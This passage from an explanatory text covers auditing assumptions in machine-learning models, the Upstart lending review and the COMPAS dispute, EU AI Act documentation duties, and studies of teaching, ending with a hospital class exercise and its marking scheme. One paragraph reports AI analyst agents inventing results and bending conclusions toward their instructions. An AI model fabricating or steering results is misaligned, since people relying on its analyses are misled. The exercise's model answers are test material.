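Participants mostly looked for assumptions after a result surprised them. For instance, if a model did much better than expected, a team would check whether the answer had leaked into the inputs. This habit catches assumptions that make a model look odd, but an accurate forecast of medical costs wouldn't prompt a check, so the assumptions behind it could go unexamined.

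Mothilal and colleagues propose writing each assumption as a premise for a stated target. Their example comes from the technical report on PaLM 2, a Google language model. The report's answer was "No" to a questionnaire item on whether the developers had prioritised any perspectives or subgroups among the people who labelled the data. If the target was an inclusive group, that answer relies on three premises: that the available people already represent everyone equally, that doing nothing is better than correcting the balance, and that hiring without priorities produces an inclusive group. Readers can easily doubt the first premise once it is written out.

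The participants volunteered through online AI communities, and the researchers picked those with the most relevant experience, so the study can't show how common these habits are. The researchers also did not test whether teams that use the format catch more errors. The reason to use it is that it takes little effort and shows an auditor what to check. For example, whether assuming normal noise is harmless depends on what the hospital uses the forecast for.

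### What the records can contradict

The simplest test uses *residuals*, the differences between actual and forecast values. In the earlier example, the model without an age × hip term is wrong by 1.5 days for every patient. Yet the average residual is zero for patients with a broken hip, patients without one, 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds, because least squares makes the errors cancel within each of these groups. The fault appears only when the auditor checks combinations of age and hip status. Among patients with a broken hip, the forecast is 1.5 days too long at age 50 and 1.5 days too short at age 80.

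For probabilities, the equivalent test is *calibration*. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of staying more than a week, about 30% should do so. Suppose 800 of 1,000 such patients have help at home and 200 don't. If 25% of the first group and 50% of the second stay more than a week, the overall figure is 30%. The model looks calibrated, but it understates the risk for people without help. An auditor can discover this only by knowing which patients have help.

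A *predictive check* compares real records with ones simulated by the fitted model. If the model gives every patient the same one-in-eight chance of going home each day, the average stay is 8 days, about the same as in Siriraj's paediatric wards. Among 1,000 stays simulated from this model, the longest is typically about 55 days. The longest at Siriraj was 272 days, so a manager shouldn't use this model to plan for very long stays. The auditor has to compare a feature that the fitting procedure did not already match. Comparing average stays would reveal nothing, because maximum likelihood sets the model's average equal to the real one.

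The graph also implies that some quantities are independent, which the auditor can test if those quantities were recorded. In the hospital's graph, the missing arrows either involve home support, which nobody recorded, or run between admissions, so the auditor can only test the graph on patients admitted more than once. If two stays by the same patient are unrelated once we know age and diagnosis, their residuals should be uncorrelated. With 300 returning patients, chance would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.11, so a correlation of 0.3 is strong evidence against the assumption. With 30 patients, that threshold rises to about 0.36, so passing the test would be only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

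### What the records cannot settle

No test on these records can show whether age is related to help at home. The auditor can still work out how much it matters. Between the ages of 40 and 60, the expected stay rises from 3 days to 5. The hospital might conclude that older patients recover more slowly and hire physiotherapists. But if older patients are more likely to lack help at home, some of them may simply be waiting for a carer. Let h be the number of days that a lack of help adds to a stay, whatever the patient's age, and let s be the share of patients who lack it. Then

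days due to lack of help = h × (s at 60 − s at 40)

If a lack of help adds 4 days to a stay (h = 4) and the share of patients without help rises from 10% to 30%, this accounts for 0.8 of the two extra days. A lack of help would have to add 10 days to a stay to account for both. A ward nurse could probably say whether that is plausible, and a survey of a hundred patients would narrow the range.

For the effect of age after 60, however, the auditor can refit the model with several reasonable curves. When several choices are open, changing one at a time can miss combinations that matter. *Multiverse analysis*, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in psychology in 2016, reruns an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. At the hospital, the auditor could try two noise distributions, include or omit the age × hip term, give patients a shared baseline or one each, and keep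 or drop the longest stays. That makes 16 models. The most useful result to record is how many patients would get a different decision, such as whether to assign them a case manager, depending on the model.

### 61,440 versions of one model

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied multiverse analysis to fairness. Their models used US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine design decisions:

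| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as inputs | 4 |
| Which racial groups to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to put numerical inputs on a common scale | 2 |
| Whether and how to group ages into bands | 4 |
| Whether and how to group incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to balance the split between training and test data | 4 |
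| Cut-off for predicting that someone is insured | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. The fairness score, called the *equalised odds difference*, uses two rates: the share of insured people whom the model correctly labels insured, and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labels insured. For each rate, the researchers found the largest gap between any two racial groups. The score is the larger of these two gaps. A score of 0 means all groups have equal rates, and 1 is the worst possible score.

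The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, while accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. The two were only weakly correlated (0.19), so models with similar accuracy often had very different fairness scores.

To find out which decisions mattered, the team divided the variation in fairness scores among the decisions and their combinations. How the data were split accounted for 37.5% of the variation, the cut-off for 8.1%, and the combination of the two for 31.3%. No other decision or combination reached 1%. On average, labelling only the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured gave the least fair models when the split was balanced by insurance status, and the fairest models with every other split. A developer who tested cut-offs with only one kind of split could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

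The split has a surprisingly large effect, given that it barely changes what a model can learn. A likely reason is that some groups are tiny. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. If the test data include only two insured people from a group, the model's success rate for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the fairness score depends on the most extreme groups. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and got very similar results, so the pattern is reproducible, but chance results for a handful of people could still produce much of the spread each time.

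A perfect score can also be meaningless. A model that labels everybody uninsured treats all groups equally and scores 0.

The second part of the study changed only how the researchers scored the models. They could compare each racial group separately or compare the white majority with everyone else combined. They could also leave small groups out of the test, or use only part of the test data, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. This gave 28 ways to score each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model, chosen because its variation was typical, scored 0.638 under the original method and a perfect 0 under another.

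Combining groups can hide a gap between them. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of insured people in the majority, 40% in one minority group and 80% in another of the same size. Compared separately, the groups differ by up to 40 percentage points. When the two minority groups are combined, their rate is 60%, the same as the majority's.

Simson and colleagues call picking the most flattering of these scores "fairness hacking" and recommend publishing all of them. They also warn against simply choosing the combination of decisions with the best fairness score. Their study covers one prediction task, and they do not claim that the same decisions will matter elsewhere. They included some practices they condemn, such as dropping minority groups, to show their effects, so the full range from 0 to 1 is wider than a careful developer would face.

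### Later work on multiverse analysis

Somebody has to decide which options are reasonable. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked members of the public to make such decisions on a citizen-science website. They used the same insurance task, with four design decisions and four evaluation decisions, giving 784,896 combinations. They propose removing options that a large majority of participants find unacceptable, and report that participants' choices could be better than developers' common practice. This makes the value judgements visible, though a majority of website visitors may not include the people the model affects. Choosing options carefully also makes the results easier to read. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects.

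The method for ranking decisions also rests on an assumption. In 2024 the team trained a random forest, a flexible prediction model, to predict the fairness scores from the decisions, then analysed the forest. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give the wrong order. In the paper's example, switching either of two decisions always raises or lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, depending on the other, while switching a third always changes it by 4 points. The old method ranks the third decision highest. The new method, which compares only models that differ in a single decision, ranks it lowest.

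The example has only eight models, which makes it hard for the forest to learn the pattern. In two larger published multiverses, the old and new methods ranked decisions similarly when both counted combined effects. The 2024 ranking is therefore probably right about what mattered most, especially as it was based on 61,440 models and had a large gap after the top three effects. However, the new paper does not reanalyse the insurance data.

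Its other example, with 12 yes-or-no decisions and 4,096 models, matters more for audits of harm. One decision cuts accuracy by 30 points, but only in the 32 models where six others are also set to "yes". This decision ranks last by average effect but first by worst case. Simson and colleagues found in 2024 that a random 1% of their models was enough to identify the most important decisions, but in this example a 1% sample would miss all 32 bad models about 72% of the time. A small sample can show which decisions usually matter, but it can't rule out rare, large failures.

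Language models have made it easy to run many analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four models run 4,946 analyses across three datasets, with one fixed hypothesis per dataset. An AI reviewer rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results, but the rest still disagreed. For example, estimates of the link between watching television news and a mismatch between people's ideology and their policy views ranged from negative to positive. The instructions also affected the conclusions. Agents told to search for supporting results endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible.

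Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the reviewer and one of the four analysts, so it may have accepted mistakes that it would have made itself. An auditor who uses agents this way should decide on the list of options before seeing any results, and publish the instructions along with every result.

### The search for a fairer lending model

The review of Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, shows how these ideas work in lending. Civil-rights and consumer groups worried about the model's use of education, such as which college an applicant had attended. In 2020 Upstart agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model. The review followed the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a lender may have to replace a model that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would meet its business needs comparably well.

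Relman Colfax (2024) found that the model approved Black applicants less often, but found no statistical evidence that any input was a close stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. An audit that looked only for such inputs would therefore have missed the difference in approval rates. The Student Borrower Protection Center (2024), a party to the agreement, adds that the review found no disparities in pricing.

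The investigators then searched for an alternative model by refitting the original with different subsets of its inputs and measuring the disparity each time (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*). They used race to compare the finished models but not to train them, because using it in training could itself have broken the law. They found what they considered a viable alternative, but Upstart updated its model before they had finished. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its new model and to later updates.

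Black and colleagues call this search inefficient because it changed only the model's inputs. The cost label in the health-care case shows that changing the prediction target can matter more than changing the inputs. However, Black and colleagues don't show that a wider search would have found a better model for Upstart.

The dispute was over what counts as comparable performance. Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations but rejected the proposed alternative, which it said would make its model unacceptably less accurate. According to the announcement on Upstart's website, the company offered its own alternative, but the investigators did not validate the company's claims, and the parties reached an impasse.

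Relman Colfax had recommended allowing for the uncertainty in how any model will perform. As with two benchmark scores, treating the models' results as independent can hide a real gap. Suppose the existing model is right about 80.0% of 10,000 loans and the alternative about 79.4%. That gap could easily be luck if the results were independent, but not if their results on the same loans have a correlation of 0.8. The lender also has to decide whether 0.6 points of accuracy is worth the loans that the existing model denies to Black applicants. It should decide how much accuracy it would give up before it searches for alternatives, when nobody knows which model that limit will favour.

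### The auditor's own assumptions

Auditors also rely on assumptions. Hutchinson and colleagues identify six assumptions behind common evaluations. One is that only the prediction and the outcome matter, which leads evaluators to discard the inputs they would need to compare groups. Another is that the test data resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Of the 195 papers with evaluations that they reviewed, 175 used test data from the same source as the training data, and only 26 reported any margin of error.

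The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. After using logistic regression to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later offences, ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

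That second conclusion depends on how the regression handles age. ProPublica used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old counted as the same age. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and falls by 0.05 points a year. If Black defendants in the middle band are 30 on average and white defendants 34, the resulting 0.2-point gap will appear in the regression as an effect of race.

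In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct part of the secret COMPAS formula from ProPublica's data. The scores seemed to follow a curve with age, although the developer's description implied a straight line. After they subtracted this curve, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

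Their reconstruction is an assumption too, and they present it as a hypothesis. It also does not remove the gap between 45% and 23%, which ProPublica calculated without regression. Rudin and colleagues showed that a simple model based only on age produces a similar gap. This helps explain where the gap could come from, but it does not help a defendant wrongly labelled high-risk. Publishing the formula would have settled how age enters the score, but not whether courts should use age this way or whether new arrests are a fair measure of reoffending.

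### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of the sixth step compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 10 requires developers to address "the formulation of assumptions" about the data they use to train and test a model, especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. The developer of a model like the one that ranked patients by cost would have to state the assumption that cost represents need. Developers must also check the data for possible biases and gaps.

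Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the main design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also state what the system is designed to optimise and explain any trade-offs they made to comply with the Act. They must write this documentation before they put the system on the market and keep it up to date.

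These duties match the first two steps of the audit fairly well but the fourth poorly. Neither provision requires a developer to refit the model under other assumptions and report whose decisions change. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but the Act does not require developers to publish it, so a patient or borrower would not normally see it.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

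Whether the hospital's model counts as high-risk depends on its use. A tool that only forecasts bed numbers probably isn't high-risk, but one that helps decide who is entitled to publicly funded home care might be. According to its introductory notes, the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was a rule of that kind, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably not have to document the assumption under the Act.

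## Teaching students to find and question assumptions

An audit works only if someone suspects the right assumption, and training in machine learning doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Black and colleagues describe a class of 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine-learning course. The instructor lectured for about 45 minutes, with examples of how a design choice at each stage of building a model can cause harm. The students then formed small teams and picked a field, such as lending or child welfare. They had 30 minutes to work out what a model in that field predicts, what harm it does, where in its development the harm arises, and what would fix it.

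Many students had trouble defining what their model predicted. The lending team said its model assessed "creditworthiness", which is not well defined, unlike whether someone repaid a loan. In the organ-transplant team, some students thought the model decided who should receive an organ, while others thought it predicted who would. A model that predicts who will receive an organ learns from past decisions, including any unfair ones.

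The teams also found it hard to link the harm to a cause. The child-welfare team tried to explain harm to Black communities by noting that the tool recorded only three racial categories: White, Black and Other. But Black families had their own category, so the coarse categories don't explain why the tool treated them worse. The lending team blamed the "biases of developers" without naming a choice the developers had made.

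The remedies often didn't match the causes. The child-welfare team proposed choosing the training cases at random, but a random sample of biased records is still biased. A team working on online exams wanted to tell students which behaviour triggers a cheating flag. Black and colleagues also count this as a mismatch, which seems a little harsh, because honest students could then avoid the behaviour. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive data collection, which Black and colleagues call correct but too vague to act on.

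The researchers themselves judged the answers, and they describe no test before the lecture and no comparison class. The activity therefore shows that a lecture full of examples was not enough for these students, but it does not measure how much they learned from the lecture.

### A course that starts with the model

Yacoby argues that most courses are poorly suited to connecting ethics to the mathematics of a model. Students can discuss how people collected data in a course about data, and error rates in a course about prediction tasks, but deeper moral and legal questions are usually taught in a separate class with no technical content. In an elective at Wellesley, a small liberal arts college, Yacoby tries to teach these questions together with the mathematics.

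Students at Wellesley first learn to draw directed graphical models of simple data, such as which health problems bring patients to an emergency room on which day of the week. They move on to continuous quantities and then to latent variables. They write their models in NumPyro, a Python library that handles the difficult calculations, so they need only single-variable calculus and some programming experience. They can change an assumption, rerun the program and see what happens to the predictions, whereas a traditional course might devote a class to the matrix algebra behind one kind of regression.

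Most of the data come from the Intergalactic Hypothetical Hospital, whose patients glow, move objects with their minds and suffer from Antenna Inflammation. In one assignment, students use data that mix several populations to work out how strong a "space beam" should be to relieve the pain. The course has no exams, and its homework contains deliberate surprises that expose a method's limits.

Yacoby pairs each group of techniques with an ethical problem. Alongside graphical models, students discuss what is lost when people are represented as data. With maximum likelihood, they ask whether choosing and fitting a model can be neutral. With predictive models, they examine real cases from health care and who holds power in them. The questions are open-ended. One student wrote that the ethics exercises in an earlier course had felt "too spoon-fed" because they led to a single correct answer.

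### Questioning maximum likelihood

Near the end of the course, students question maximum likelihood, which they have used all semester. *The Ethics of Machine Learning*, a chapter of the course textbook, asks which group a regression will fit better if the data come from a majority and a minority, and what harm could follow. Yacoby argues that the regression will fit the majority better. Students also reflect on why they had accepted the method without questioning it.

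They then add a latent variable and determine whether it helps. Suppose x is a patient's age and y the dose of a drug the patient needs. The original graph has an arrow from x to y. The students add a circle z for the patient's unrecorded group, with an arrow from z to y. Because the records don't contain z, they have to average over it:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z) × p(y | x, z)

E[y | x] = Σ_z p(z) × E[y | x, z]

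Say that 90% of patients need one more unit for every ten years of age and the other 10% need one unit less. The expected dose then rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 units per decade. As patients in the minority get older, the model raises their dose when it should lower it. Ordinary least squares without z would find the same slope, given enough data.

Yacoby reports that many students felt empowered because they could propose a new kind of regression that overcomes the problem. As in the earlier dose example, the new regression overcomes it only if the hospital stops using the average. The exercise is good partly because students who finish the algebra can see that this obvious repair isn't enough.

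### What the history of eugenics shows

The same unit covers eugenics, a movement that tried to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were leading eugenicists and also founders of modern statistics. Students read about them and consider whether the movement's ideas survive in today's methods.

One of Yacoby's examples is a 1925 paper by Pearson and Margaret Moul in the *Annals of Eugenics*, about Russian and Polish Jewish children in Britain. Pearson and Moul invoked "the cold light of statistical inquiry" to justify claiming that Jewish immigrant girls were intellectually inferior, and hoped to influence immigration policy. A gap in measured intelligence could support that claim only under two assumptions that no calculation on the scores could establish: that the measurements captured inborn ability equally well in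 both groups, and that language, schooling and poverty did not contribute to the gap.

This history is a good warning against treating numbers as neutral. The textbook chapter compares the eugenicists' wish to "let the data speak for itself" with the praise of deep learning as "data-driven". The comparison is fair in one respect, since neural networks also depend on their designers' choices.

But the history doesn't show that a method is biased today because a eugenicist invented it. The chapter looks for eugenic ideals in the mathematics of maximum likelihood and suggests squared error as a possible example. Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss connected it to the normal distribution in 1809. Both were calculating orbits, more than a decade before Galton was born. Squared error favours whichever group supplies most of the data, whatever the analyst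 believes about heredity.

The chapter also credits some methods to the wrong people. It names Fisher as the inventor of linear regression, which Galton was using before Fisher was born. It says Cyril Burt proposed factor analysis and Charles Spearman refined it, but Spearman's paper came out in 1904 and Burt's in 1909.

The eugenicists' writings are evidence of their motives, but not of how their methods affect people now. The chapter makes a stronger argument when it tells students that they are entitled to question these methods because people invented them about a century ago. It leaves the class to decide whether we should stop using the tools.

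### What the Wellesley students reported

Yacoby surveyed the class anonymously, and the results cover 12 of the 16 students. The table shows how many agreed "somewhat" or "strongly" with some of the statements.

| Statement | Students who agreed |
|---|---|
| I enjoyed the ethical content | 11 (92%) |
| I feel less intimidated by machine learning | 11 (92%) |
| The derivations enhanced my learning | 10 (83%) |
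| The mathematics helped me understand the ethics | 12 (100%) |
| The ethics helped me understand the mathematics | 9 (75%) |
| I feel better prepared to join public conversations about AI | 12 (100%) |
| I feel better prepared to reason about power dynamics | 12 (100%) |
| I feel better prepared to evaluate a system in its social context | 12 (100%) |
| I related topics outside class to the invented hospital | 6 (50%) |

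These results are encouraging for a demanding course, especially as most students began it doubting their technical ability. But they are self-reports from a small group who had chosen the course. If the four missing students had all disagreed, the scores of 100% would drop to 75%. Yacoby acknowledges that the evaluation had no control group and no follow-up. Even the survey item about interrogating a model's mathematical assumptions measures only how prepared students feel, so it doesn't show whether they would find those assumptions in practice.

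The course may be hard to copy because Yacoby designed it for 18 students and many instructors feel unqualified to teach ethics. In *Probabilistic Foundations of Predictive ML*, Yacoby describes a new first course for spring 2026 that covers part of the original material, which makes room for more topics in the second course.

### Other ways of teaching it

Three other studies used different methods. In *Value Cards*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) had students at Carnegie Mellon University argue over which of eight models should predict reoffending. Cards listed each model's error rates for Black and white defendants. Some teams also got role cards for speaking as a judge, a defendant, a community member or a fairness advocate. Some got a checklist of social impacts.

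*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students at Northeastern University before and after philosophers taught one or two sessions in their ordinary computing courses. *Teaching the Intuition Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Hammond and Varughese, 2026) studied a summer course at Texas A&M University in which students solved machine-learning problems by hand, without code.

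| Study | What students learned | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 56 students | Error rates, trade-offs and the interests of different groups | Quiz before and 7 days after; number of performance measures students considered important | Quiz score rose from 0.68 to 0.84; measures chosen rose from 2.3 to 2.8 |
| Kopec and colleagues, 189 students | How to identify the people a technology affects and the conflicts between their values | Agreement with four statements, from 1 to 5 | Belief that design involves values throughout rose from 3.87 to 4.21; belief that whatever is legal is moral fell from 1.80 to 1.61 |
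| Hammond and Varughese, 11 students | Probability, evaluation and how models fail | One written test and project reports | No earlier test, so no change to report |

The quizzes in the Value Cards study are the best evidence of learning, because they tested what students could do. But the first quiz was about reoffending and the second about loans, so one may have been harder than the other. Students could also have learned from the first quiz or from other classes that week. Every team used some version of the cards, so the study can't separate the cards' effect from these other factors.

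More material did not always help. Teams with the checklist but no role cards rated their understanding of the other groups' perspectives lowest, at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for teams that had only the model cards. Some students said their role made them more stubborn.

One student's question suggests that the activity did not resolve the difficulty with causes. The student wondered whether bias came from a dataset that was 70% white, but Shen and colleagues had balanced the data, with 1,500 defendants from each group.

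As a check, the Northeastern survey also asked students how sure they had been of their choice of degree before they enrolled, which an ethics session can't change. The average answer still rose by 0.08 points, the same increase as for agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice. After the researchers adjusted for this drift, only the two changes in the table remained statistically significant. Of the 431 students enrolled, 44% gave usable answers both times. In one session, students had practised diagnosing sources of bias in a child-welfare tool, but the survey measured their attitudes, not their diagnoses.

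The Texas test comes closest to measuring whether students can find assumptions. All eleven students calculated that a classifier was 99.72% accurate and recognised that the figure was misleading, because the model missed the rare cases it was supposed to find. One student also declined to infer a sequence of hidden states because the question didn't give the necessary probabilities. There was no earlier test or comparison group, so we can't tell whether they learned this in the course. Hammond was both the instructor and the researcher, though a second person checked the coding of the answers.

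Other promising teaching methods have less formal evidence behind them. *Effective Strategies For Teaching Machine Learning* (Moosvi, Fund and colleagues, 2026) collects the methods of six instructors. Many of them set exercises using data in which one person supplies several records, so that a careless split between training and test data makes the model look better than it is. One has students reproduce a flawed published finding, correct the evaluation and see the model's apparent success shrink or vanish. The instructor reports that students become sceptical of results that look too good, but calls this evidence anecdotal. Students need such teaching, as 93% of projects in one course the paper cites misused their evaluation data in some way. *Safety, AI Ethics, and Education* (Alvarez, 2025) evaluates an undergraduate course on responsible AI using students' feedback and their perceptions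 before and after it.

None of these studies tests whether students are better at finding hidden assumptions after the teaching than before. A suitable test would use two unfamiliar cases of similar difficulty. Half the students would analyse the first case before the course and the second afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse. A comparison class would take the same tests, and the markers would not know who wrote which answer or when. Researchers would need about 64 students in each class, four times the Wellesley enrolment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two classes' scores.

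### A class exercise

This exercise takes about 75 minutes and contains three planted assumptions: a distribution, a functional form and a dependency. Students should work alone for the first ten minutes and then in pairs, with a spreadsheet. Nobody has yet tested the exercise on students.

A hospital sends nurses to patients' homes for four weeks after discharge. Twelve patients have each gone home twice, and the table shows how many visits the nurses made each time.

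| Patient | Age | Lives | Visits, first discharge | Visits, second discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 70 | With someone | 1 | 1 |
| B | Under 70 | With someone | 2 | 2 |
| C | Under 70 | With someone | 3 | 3 |
| D | Under 70 | Alone | 2 | 3 |
| E | Under 70 | Alone | 4 | 4 |
| F | Under 70 | Alone | 6 | 5 |
| G | 70 or over | With someone | 3 | 2 |
| H | 70 or over | With someone | 4 | 4 |
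| I | 70 or over | With someone | 5 | 6 |
| J | 70 or over | Alone | 10 | 11 |
| K | 70 or over | Alone | 14 | 14 |
| L | 70 or over | Alone | 18 | 17 |

Of the 144 visits, nurses made 72 in the first week after discharge, 36 in the second, 24 in the third and 12 in the fourth. Students also receive the hospital's plan:

- **Forecast.** Least squares on the 24 discharges gives: visits = 0 + 6 if the patient is 70 or over + 6 if the patient lives alone.
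- **Rota.** Each patient will get a quarter of the forecast visits every week.
- **Funding.** Living alone adds 6 visits, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 8.4. The region pays for extra nurses if the whole range is above 3.5, so the hospital will apply.

**Questions**

1. What must be true for each part of the plan to work?
2. Which of these assumptions can you test with the data? Test them.
3. If an assumption is false, who loses, and compared with whom?
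4. What change would correct the error? Would more records of the same kind help?
5. Name an important assumption that these data cannot test. What would you collect to test it?

**Model answers**

*Functional form.* The forecast assumes that living alone adds the same number of visits at any age. In the order of the table, the four groups' forecasts are 0, 6, 6 and 12 visits, but their actual averages are 2, 4, 4 and 14. Patients under 70 who live with someone would get no visits, although every one of them had at least one each time. Older patients who live alone would get two visits too few, and the other two groups would get two too many. More records would not fix these errors, but adding a term for patients who are 70 or over and live alone makes all four forecasts match the actual averages.

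*Distribution.* The rota assumes that visits spread evenly over four weeks, but half of them fell in the first week. The average patient had 3 visits that week and would now get 1.5. If older patients who live alone follow the same pattern, they need 7 visits in the first week and would get 3. The hospital should divide visits according to the recorded weekly shares of 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. A very good answer adds that the even split does no harm if the hospital discharges similar patients at a steady rate and uses the split only to plan the total number of nurses.

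*Dependency.* The funding claim treats 24 discharges from 12 patients as independent. But the two counts for one patient never differ by more than one visit, while patients in the same group differ by up to eight, so a patient's second discharge adds very little information. If students average each patient's two counts and refit the formula to 12 rows, the range widens to between 2.0 and 10.0, which fails the region's test. Adding the missing term for older patients who live alone narrows it to between 3.2 and 8.8, which still fails. If the region overlooked this dependency, it could pay for nurses that patients elsewhere need more. Records from new patients would help much more than a third discharge from each of the same 12.

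The plan assumes that patients needed only the visits they received, and this assumption cannot be tested with the data. If nurses were short of time, some patients needed more visits than they got. The hospital could ask nurses, before the nurses see the rota, to record how many visits each patient needs.

**Marking scheme**

The scheme gives 6 marks for each planted assumption and 2 for question 5, for a total of 20. It gives marks for the specific links between harm, cause and remedy that students in Black and colleagues' class found difficult to make. The examples are for the functional form.

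| The student... | Marks | Earns full marks | Earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the assumption and the conclusion that needs it | 1 | "The forecast is right only if living alone adds as many visits at 50 as at 80" | "The model makes assumptions" |
| Tests it with the data | 2 | Compares 0, 6, 6 and 12 with 2, 4, 4 and 14 | "The model looks inaccurate" |
| Says who loses, and compared with whom | 1 | "Under-70s who live with someone get two visits too few, and those who live alone get two too many" | "Patients could suffer" |
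| Proposes a remedy that fits the cause | 2 | "Add a term for patients who are both 70 or over and alone" | "Collect more data" |

A correct test with an arithmetic slip earns 1 of the 2 marks, and so does a remedy that would reduce the error without removing it. For question 5, students get 1 mark for the assumption and 1 for data that could prove it wrong. Markers should accept any sensible assumption there, including ones the teacher hadn't thought of.
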